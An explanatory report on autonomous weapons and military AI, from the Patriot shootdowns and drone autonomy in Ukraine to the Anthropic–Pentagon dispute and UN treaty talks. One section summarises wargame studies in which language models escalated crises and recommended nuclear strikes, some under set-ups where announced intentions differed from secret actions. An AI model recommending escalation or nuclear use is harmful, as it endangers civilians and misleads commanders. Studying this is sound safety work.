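Shortage of time clearly mattered, but Carlson had about the same few minutes and got the answer right. Rogers was also partly responsible for the pressure he was under, because he had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after one of them fired near his helicopter.

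### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can either wait for an operator's approval before firing (semi-automatic mode) or fire unless an operator stops it (automatic mode). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a friendly aircraft would never appear. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought its designers had carried the idea over to crowded airspace without enough thought.

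On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both its crew. The computer had classified the descending jet as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered every such missile in the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) adds that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, but that their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. (The inquiry calls the battery "autonomous", but this means that it was cut off from its headquarters.)

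Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and instead hit an American F-18, killing the pilot.

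Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the same month, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. That was about one for every 20,000 flights, but it made up 18% of the 11 targets Patriot fired at. When real threats are rare, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the alarms false, so an operator who trusts every alarm will eventually kill people on their own side.

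Afterwards, an army briefing recommended running the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The air force went further and stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission, so this more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

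Hawley had described these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and the army had done little about them. He also doubted that keeping a person at the controls was much of a safeguard, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in seconds. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### The 2015 open letter

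In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". By January 2016, 3,037 researchers in AI and robotics had signed it, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The signatories thought the world was years, not decades, away from weapons such as small armed helicopters that hunt for people matching a description.

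They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could buy them for assassinations or ethnic killing.

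The argument that autonomous weapons would spread because they are cheap is convincing, but it doesn't depend much on an arms race, since one country that exported them freely could have the same effect. Their low cost also makes arms control harder. Inspectors can watch uranium plants, but a factory that makes civilian drones needs few changes to make armed ones, and the difference between a piloted and an autonomous drone may be only software.

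The signatories compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported successful bans on chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet biological programme weakens that comparison, since thousands of scientists worked on it after their government had signed the ban. The letter brought more attention to an existing campaign for a treaty, which had to deal with both problems.

### Machine speed and the risk of a "flash war"

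Speed is a separate worry, and it would exist even if autonomous weapons stayed expensive and only great powers had them. Suppose a ship detects missiles 20 kilometres away and its defences need ten seconds to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would arrive in 67 seconds, leaving a person 57 seconds to decide whether to fire. At 1,500 metres a second, it would arrive in about 13 seconds, leaving three. The navy could keep requiring human approval and accept more losses, or let the machine fire without it.

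If one military lets machines make decisions to gain speed, its rival's commanders must choose whether to do the same. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States would do if competitors used machines that made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Both sides face a security dilemma and may end up with less control over their forces and no advantage in speed. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre compares this competition to the one between predators and prey, which both evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other.

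Automated systems can also react to each other in ways their owners did not intend. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's at 1.270589 times the first. Neither rule would have caused trouble alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% in every round. At that rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million in 52 rounds. The book reached about $23.7 million before a person intervened. In Richardson's unstable arms races, each side's reaction magnifies the other's in the same way.

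Stock markets have had more serious accidents. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. An automatic five-second pause in trading of one important contract helped to stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

A "flash war" would be the military version, but its deaths could not be undone the way the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. For example, two countries could have drones patrolling a disputed border, all programmed to return fire. If one drone misread a sensor and shot, the other side's drones would shoot back, more would join in, and missile batteries further away could treat the fighting as an attack. By the time officers understood what started it, people would be dead and both governments would be under pressure to retaliate.

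The comparison with markets has limits, because a missile takes time to fly and an army can run out of missiles, while a trading computer can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. A flash war is therefore more likely between forces that are already close together than between forces on different continents. Armies also have reason to avoid one, because commanders want to control their forces. A good machine can give people more time to decide. Long-range radar was supposed to do this for the crew of the Vincennes, but the ship was too close to the airport to benefit.

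No flash war had happened by 2021, so the case for worrying about one was still mostly theoretical. The false alarm of 1983 suggests how useful a human pause can be. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to start with more. An automatic system would not have taken the small number into account unless its designers had anticipated it.

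### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. It does not act out of anger or revenge, and it could record what the soldiers around it did. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

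His proposed safeguard was an "ethical governor", a program between the robot's targeting software and its weapon. It would block any attack that broke a rule and would require a positive reason to attack, so the robot would do nothing by default. Christof Heyns, a UN investigator whose 2013 report Rešlová also reproduces, noted that it is fair to compare robots with how humans actually behave, which is not always a high standard. If machines did better, he added, armies might have a duty to use them.

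Arkin cited the Vincennes in support. The investigators' findings are consistent with his view that a machine reading the radar data directly would not have mistaken the climbing aircraft for a diving fighter. The Tornado case is evidence against his argument, because Patriot's software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. A governor can apply the rules only to what the sensors and software have identified, and recognising a civilian or a surrendering soldier is much harder than recognising a climbing aircraft. Arkin accepted that the technology was not ready and favoured a moratorium until it was, but not a permanent ban.

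He was describing what a careful army could build. In an arms race, a robot that holds fire until its target is confirmed may lose to one that fires sooner, and its owner would be tempted to loosen the governor's limits. Cheap robots would reduce this temptation, since an army can afford to lose them, but they are also the most likely to reach people who never wanted a governor.

### The American directive

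In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, one of the first national policies on autonomous weapons. It required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, although many people have thought it did.

The directive required three senior officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Exceptions included defensive systems such as Phalanx, as long as a person supervised them and they did not select people as targets. The directive also barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones from choosing new targets by themselves if the radio link was lost.

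A revision in January 2023 kept the phrase about human judgement and most of the review process. It added the department's principles for the ethical use of AI, set up a working group to advise on reviews, and widened the exceptions to cover the defence of unmanned vehicles.

The directive shows that a leading military power could slow itself down without a treaty. But the restraint was limited, because from the start the deputy defence secretary could waive the senior review for urgent military need, which is when competition would be strongest.

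### Scharre's case against calling it a race

Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, argued in 2021 that military AI was not an arms race. His main evidence was an estimate that AI research took up about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal 2020. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it was unrelated to weapons.

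He was right that spending did not meet Wallace's test. But the signatories of the 2015 letter feared these weapons precisely because they would be cheap, and a spending test is a poor way to detect a race in cheap weapons. Budgets are also a poor measure of how much authority armies are giving to machines, since changing a setting from manual to automatic costs almost nothing.

Scharre still thought competition was dangerous, partly because of speed and partly because armies might skip safety tests to field AI before their rivals. His best example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous loss of lift during descent. In April 2000, such a loss of lift caused a crash that killed 19 people.

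The pressure on the Osprey came from a funding deadline, however, not from a rival's aircraft. The case is good evidence that armed forces cut testing when they are in a hurry, but weaker evidence that international competition causes the hurry. Scharre's worry that talk of a race could itself encourage shortcuts is plausible, and the false belief in a missile gap had similar effects on American missile programmes. Scharre wanted the United States to spend more on testing, publicise its standards and encourage rivals to adopt similar ones.

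### The disputed drone attack in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive by Libya's UN-backed government a year earlier against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. According to the panel, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

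Newspapers soon reported that a robot might have hunted down people by itself for the first time, but the panel never stated for certain that such weapons had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes. The panel did not distinguish the Kargu-2's actions from those of ordinary drones, and its phrase "remotely engaged" suggests that a person may have been in control. The Verge also quoted a phrase about "significant casualties" as if it referred to Haftar's troops, but in the original it refers to their air-defence systems.

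The manufacturer's chief executive denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, and The EurAsian Times quoted him as saying that an operator presses a button. Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied it but conceded that such a capability was technically possible, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both men had an interest in the answer, as did the company's marketing department, which had advertised software on the drone that could respond to vehicles and people.

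The evidence supports the claim that Turkey supplied a weapon that could probably attack by itself, but not the claim that the weapon did so in Libya. Kallenborn thought the panel had strongly implied autonomous use, while Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, thought nobody could tell. The question may be impossible to settle, since a Kargu-2 looks the same from the ground whether a person or a program is flying it.

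Even if the attack happened as the newspapers described, it was unusual for its time. In August 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross told governments that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against objects, for short periods, under close supervision and in places without civilians. It also warned of growing military interest in using them in cities, over larger areas and with less supervision.

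## Autonomous targeting in the drone war and military programmes, 2022–2026

When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies did most of their killing with artillery. Within three years small drones had overtaken it. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which carries a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot wearing video goggles steers it into the target. A basic one costs a few hundred dollars, so an army can afford to use several on one truck.

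### From radio control to software

The pilot and the drone communicate by radio, and both armies soon learned to jam the signal. The connection is hardest to maintain over the last few hundred metres, because the drone is close to the enemy's jammers and the ground starts to block the signal as the drone descends. Crews switched to new frequencies, and the other side began jamming those too.

In 2024 Russian units began using large numbers of drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukraine copied the idea. The cable adds weight, catches on trees and limits most flights to 10 or 20 kilometres. But no jammer can interfere with it, and the pilot has a clear picture until impact, so this step in the competition made human control more reliable.

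A different fix is software on the drone that keeps following a target the pilot has picked on the screen, even if the link fails. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* reports that many Ukrainian drones now have this "target lock", and that people still largely choose the targets. Once the link drops, however, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the target. Interceptor drones, which chase other drones, work in much the same way. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), an operator locks on to the incoming drone and the interceptor flies the rest of the way alone, despite bad weather or jamming.

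Long flights create another pressure to automate targeting. Ukraine uses the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, against Russian supply lines. A weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. If so, no person chooses the individual targets. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants each operator to handle more drones, which leaves less time for each decision.

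| Method | Problem it addresses | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drone | Cheap, accurate strikes | Pilot | Pilot |
| Fibre-optic cable | Jamming | Pilot | Pilot |
| Target lock | Jamming and lost signals | Pilot | Software |
| Interceptor with target lock | Jamming, weather, pilot error | Operator | Software |
| Search of an area | Distance, too few operators | Software, within an area people set | Software |

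Jamming therefore mostly takes away people's control over the last few seconds of an attack. The pressure to let software choose the target comes more from distance and a shortage of operators than from jamming. Some ways of countering jamming don't require autonomous targeting. Russia's guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the improvement to better satellite navigation.

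### Who picks the target

The best-documented demonstration is a Ukrainian trial reported in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. A drone with an even chance of hitting would pass half the time, so the result suggests that most of the drones were more accurate than that. The published conditions did not require a drone to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. The ministry also announced that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, but did not give the starting number. It said that a human always decides whether to use force.

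Accounts differ on how autonomous the Hornet is. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes a system for autonomous detection, tracking and engagement. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from the fighting for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described less autonomy to Business Insider. He said the drone stays connected to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and target lock takes over when a steep dive breaks the connection. Both accounts could be right, since crews may use the drone in either way.

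Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. The military analyst Rob Lee, quoted in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), says automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Russian attacks that day killed at least 24 people, but it is not clear whether any died because a machine chose the target.

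Anews points out that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack. Both armies almost certainly have weapons that can choose targets, and Ukraine probably uses one of them routinely. To prove that a weapon chose its own target in a given strike, an investigator would need the drone's settings and software logs, which armies keep secret. A manufacturer's description shows at most what a weapon can do.

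### Production, hit rates and cost

Ukraine's military expected to receive about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as the year before, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). Kryzhanivska reported in November that the government had set aside about €30 billion for 9 million drones in 2026. That averages roughly €3,300 each, across everything from simple FPV drones to long-range ones. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, five times as many as in 2024, according to a British estimate reported in Ukrinform's *In 2025, Russia launches five times more kamikaze drones against Ukraine* (2026).

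Ukraine's defence ministry provides the fullest figures for results. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports the 2025 figures, and Kyiv Independent (2026) and *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026) report those for 2026.

| Ukrainian claims | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful drone strikes | 819,737 | More than 800,000 |
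| Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones | More than 240,000 | 193,500 |
| Drones' share of all targets hit | About 80% | More than 90% |

The ministry says it has video of each strike, which makes these figures better supported than most wartime claims. But video often cannot show how badly someone was wounded, and Ukraine awards units points for confirmed hits, which gives crews a reason to overstate their results. The last row counts targets, including vehicles and equipment, rather than casualties. Ukrainian officials have attributed around 70% of casualties on both sides to drones.

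Ukraine claimed about one strike in 2025 for every 3.7 FPV drones it expected to receive, a rough success rate of 27%. The true rate for FPV drones could be higher, because some were still in storage, or lower, because reusable bomber drones made some of the strikes. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that on-board software raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $50 and claims that it multiplies the success rate by up to four, which is possible only if the rate was 25% or less before. Neither figure comes from a test of the same crews against the same targets with and without the software.

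An army would buy the module even if the company were exaggerating badly. Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits one time in four, so each hit costs $2,000. A $50 module pays for itself if the hit rate rises from 25% to 27.5%. If the rate doubles to 50%, each hit costs $1,100. The army saves this money whether or not the enemy has the same software, although the module is valuable in large part because the enemy jams drones.

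### American, Chinese and Russian programmes

The Pentagon's 2027 request would triple spending on drones and defences against them, to more than $74 billion, according to ExecutiveGov. Most of the money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which has absorbed Replicator, an earlier plan to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. But Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the group's $54.6 billion is in the regular budget. The rest depends on a separate $350 billion bill, which seemed to have reached a dead end by early December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

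Congress has been willing to spend much less. A House committee approved $1 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate's version provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the group, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Even $1 billion would be more than four times what the group received for 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June he would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding.

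China and Russia do not publish their total spending on autonomous weapons, so a comparison has to use their whole military budgets. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but observers cannot tell from a parade how much of the targeting the machines do. Russia has the most combat experience of the three, and Lee expects it to build more Geran drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to add AI to them.

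| | Prominent autonomous or uncrewed systems | Growth in total military spending |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Cheap drones and software to co-ordinate them | 42% requested for 2027, but about 4–9% without the separate bill |
| China | Uncrewed combat aircraft and submarines | 7.2% announced for 2025 |
| Russia | Geran and Molniya attack drones with AI guidance | About 38% in 2024, during a war |

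The lower American figure follows from the $1.5 trillion request. Bloomberg Government reported that the request is 42% more than this year's budget, which would make this year's budget about $1.06 trillion. The regular part of the request is between $1.1 and $1.15 trillion.

Wallace's test for an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than about 10% after inflation on both sides, because of their rivalry. The United States and China do not meet it on these figures. If Congress passed the whole request, US spending would grow by more than 10%, but China's would not. Russia's spending grew by well over 10% in 2024, but it was paying for an invasion, and Huntington limited the term to peacetime. Russia and Ukraine are nevertheless improving their drones in direct response to each other, which is a very fast qualitative arms race in every respect except that they are at war.

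### Anthropic's refusal

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted contractors to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, though better models could one day remove that objection.

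In February 2026 Hegseth and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label the government more often applies to foreign adversaries. Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that defence contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in military work.

Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose on classified systems. Within hours of Hegseth's declaration, OpenAI announced an agreement that also allowed all lawful uses. OpenAI said the contract barred using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. That limit is weaker than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack.

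The courts have so far split, because the government used two different laws:

- In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against a designation under a law that defines a supply chain risk mainly as sabotage by an adversary. She called it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports.
- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a designation under a broader law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

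The appeals court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but it accepted the Pentagon's fear that restrictions built into Claude might stop it from working when commanders needed it. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in the law more broadly than Congress meant, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative site PJ Media. The ruling bars Claude from Defense Department work but not from use elsewhere in the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

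Anthropic's refusal kept its own product out of such weapons but did not stop the Pentagon from getting similar AI on the terms it wanted. The refusal also could not have had much effect on the weapons now in use, because a drone's target lock runs on a small computer-vision module and does not need a large language model. The dispute made the question public and may have encouraged OpenAI to write some limits into its contract.

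A supplier can have a much larger effect when its customer has no substitute. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian drone crews. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed. Some of those crews were trying to shoot down Russian attack drones, so the restrictions weakened Ukraine's defence against them. The Pentagon could turn to other companies when Anthropic refused, but a joint refusal by the leading AI companies would have been much harder to get around.

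### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are more likely to use language models to advise commanders than to steer drones. Researchers have tested how models behave in that role by giving them imaginary crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having each one control all eight nations in a fictional world for 14 turns. All five models escalated and built up their nations' armed forces, although they could have disarmed. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% or less of actions for the four models trained to be safe and follow instructions, and about 7% for the fifth, which lacked that training. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used.

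Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% included threats of all-out nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a time limit, where it escalated much further. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases the simulation had randomly replaced the model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

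Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got results that look far less alarming. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers about escalation, although threats of nuclear use made up 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap arises because Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in almost half the games. The rest probably comes from the set-up, in which the models faced an opponent who could hit back and every game had a winner and a loser.

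*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a model's advice on nuclear use depends on the set-up. Models advised a country that had nuclear weapons, expected to win and faced no possible retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93% of runs, even when its side was already winning, yet the same model almost never chose nuclear use in the study by Jensen and colleagues. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

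None of these experiments shows what a government would do. The players had no voters, allies or families, and no officers who might refuse an order. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. They let models reject the listed options in a sample of arms-control questions. More than half the answers rejected them, and all of those proposed conditional co-operation instead. Forcing a choice may therefore make models look less co-operative than they are.

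The experiments are better evidence of how reliable the advice is. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. A staff officer who asks once could easily mistake a chance result for a considered judgement. If both sides in a crisis had AI advisers that readily suggest threats, the crisis could escalate even with people making every decision, though more slowly than in a "flash war" between machines.

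### More power, more precision or more users

Judging by casualties per ton of explosive, drones have mainly given armies more precision, not more explosive power. A small charge can now do what once took many shells. If each of the 9 million drones in Ukraine's plan for 2026 carried two kilograms of explosive, together they would hold about 18 kilotons, slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb. On the same assumption, the strikes of 2025 would have delivered less than two kilotons, yet Ukraine says they killed or seriously wounded more than 240,000 soldiers.

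Precision protects civilians only if the people using the weapon intend to spare them and the person or program choosing the target can recognise them. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in the Kherson region. The pilots could see their victims on video. Lee's warning about recognition errors suggests that software choosing targets will also kill civilians by mistake.

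The availability of these weapons has probably changed more than their power or precision. An armed group can build an FPV drone from parts bought online, and rebels in Myanmar and drug cartels in Mexico already use armed drones. These groups still need trained pilots and a working radio link, but cheap guidance modules reduce the need for both. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless governments prohibit them.

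## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

Governments have been discussing such a prohibition in Geneva since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot spare civilians. The convention is a framework, and its rules are in protocols that states add to it, such as those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can stop a proposal that all the others support. They last agreed to restrict a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing up explosives left behind after a war.)

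### From the first meetings to the agreed elements

In 2013 campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots, and that November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

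The talks then made little progress. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the 2021 review conference that its decisions were "missed opportunities" (ICRC, 2021). In *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), Human Rights Watch blames India, Israel, Russia and the United States for repeatedly using the consensus rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty.

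In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more modest task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, which could be anything from a treaty to a declaration. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft throughout the talks. The group met formally for only 30 days in three years and adopted the elements in the early hours of 5 September 2026.

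In den Bosch summarised the elements a few days later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that the laws of war apply. They require human judgement and control to make sure attacks comply with those laws. They also include measures to reduce risks and hold people accountable.

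Russia and the United States had weakened the text before agreeing to it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version leaves out ethics, the design and development of weapons, and any mention of whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. RBC-Ukraine reported that the two delegations also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. In den Bosch said the measures on risk depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, so the idea of predictability partly survived.

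### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

The ICRC and most campaigners want a two-part treaty. One part would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict well enough, and the other would restrict the rest. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," the ICRC's Cordula Droege said in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

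The restrictions the ICRC proposed in 2021 would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objects, such as tanks or incoming missiles. Armies would have to limit how long the weapons operate, over what area and against how many targets. They would also have to keep the weapons away from civilians and have someone supervising who can switch them off.

Applied to weapons that exist or that engineers could build, the proposal would work roughly like this:

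| Weapon | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship defence gun | Restrict | It fires at missiles close to the ship, and the crew can switch it off |
| Harpy loitering munition | Restrict | It attacks radars, but may search for hours |
| Drone with target lock | Leave mostly alone | The pilot chooses the target |
| Drone that hunts people matching a description | Prohibit | It targets people |
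| Weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules after launch | Prohibit | Nobody can say in advance what it will attack |

The limits on time matter because they also limit the area a weapon can strike. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can get about 8 kilometres away in five minutes, so it could strike anywhere in an area of roughly 220 square kilometres. In two hours it could strike anywhere in an area of about 126,000 square kilometres, which is nearly the size of Greece and too large for any officer to know which civilians are in it.

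The second part of the treaty would also cover more of the weapons now in use. A drone searching for military trucks targets an object, even though it will probably kill the driver, so the ban on targeting people would not apply to it.

### The Seventh Review Conference

By September 2026, 76 states supported starting negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of the year. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, to start negotiating rules. They hoped to finish within a year. The United States suggested allowing five years, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

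On the first day Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced much of the discussion into informal meetings. Later in the week it demanded changes to passages of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. Diplomats who took part told The Guardian, according to RBC-Ukraine, that the Russians were stalling deliberately while the Americans sought wording everyone could accept. The American delegation also said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week, but it would not commit to a binding treaty.

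The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, following hours of argument over a handful of words, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. In remarks reported by Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations would not accept one of those words, "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and can recommend its legal form, including a binding protocol.

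This is a small step forward, because the group used to list possible elements of an instrument and now has to write the instrument itself. But any party can still block the text in 2028, or refuse to accept it as anything more than a declaration. Time may also be short, since the group would have only 20 days at its previous pace of ten days a year. The United States had said in September that the work would need more sessions and specialist subgroups. That is reasonable for a technical text, but it would also suit a government that is in no hurry to finish.

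Reuters counted about 100 countries in favour of binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. RBC-Ukraine adds Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey to the opponents. Listing France as an opponent is too simple, because it had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and in November it tried to combine binding and non-binding rules. Turkey opposed binding rules much more firmly. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said on the expert group's last day that the group's work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument.

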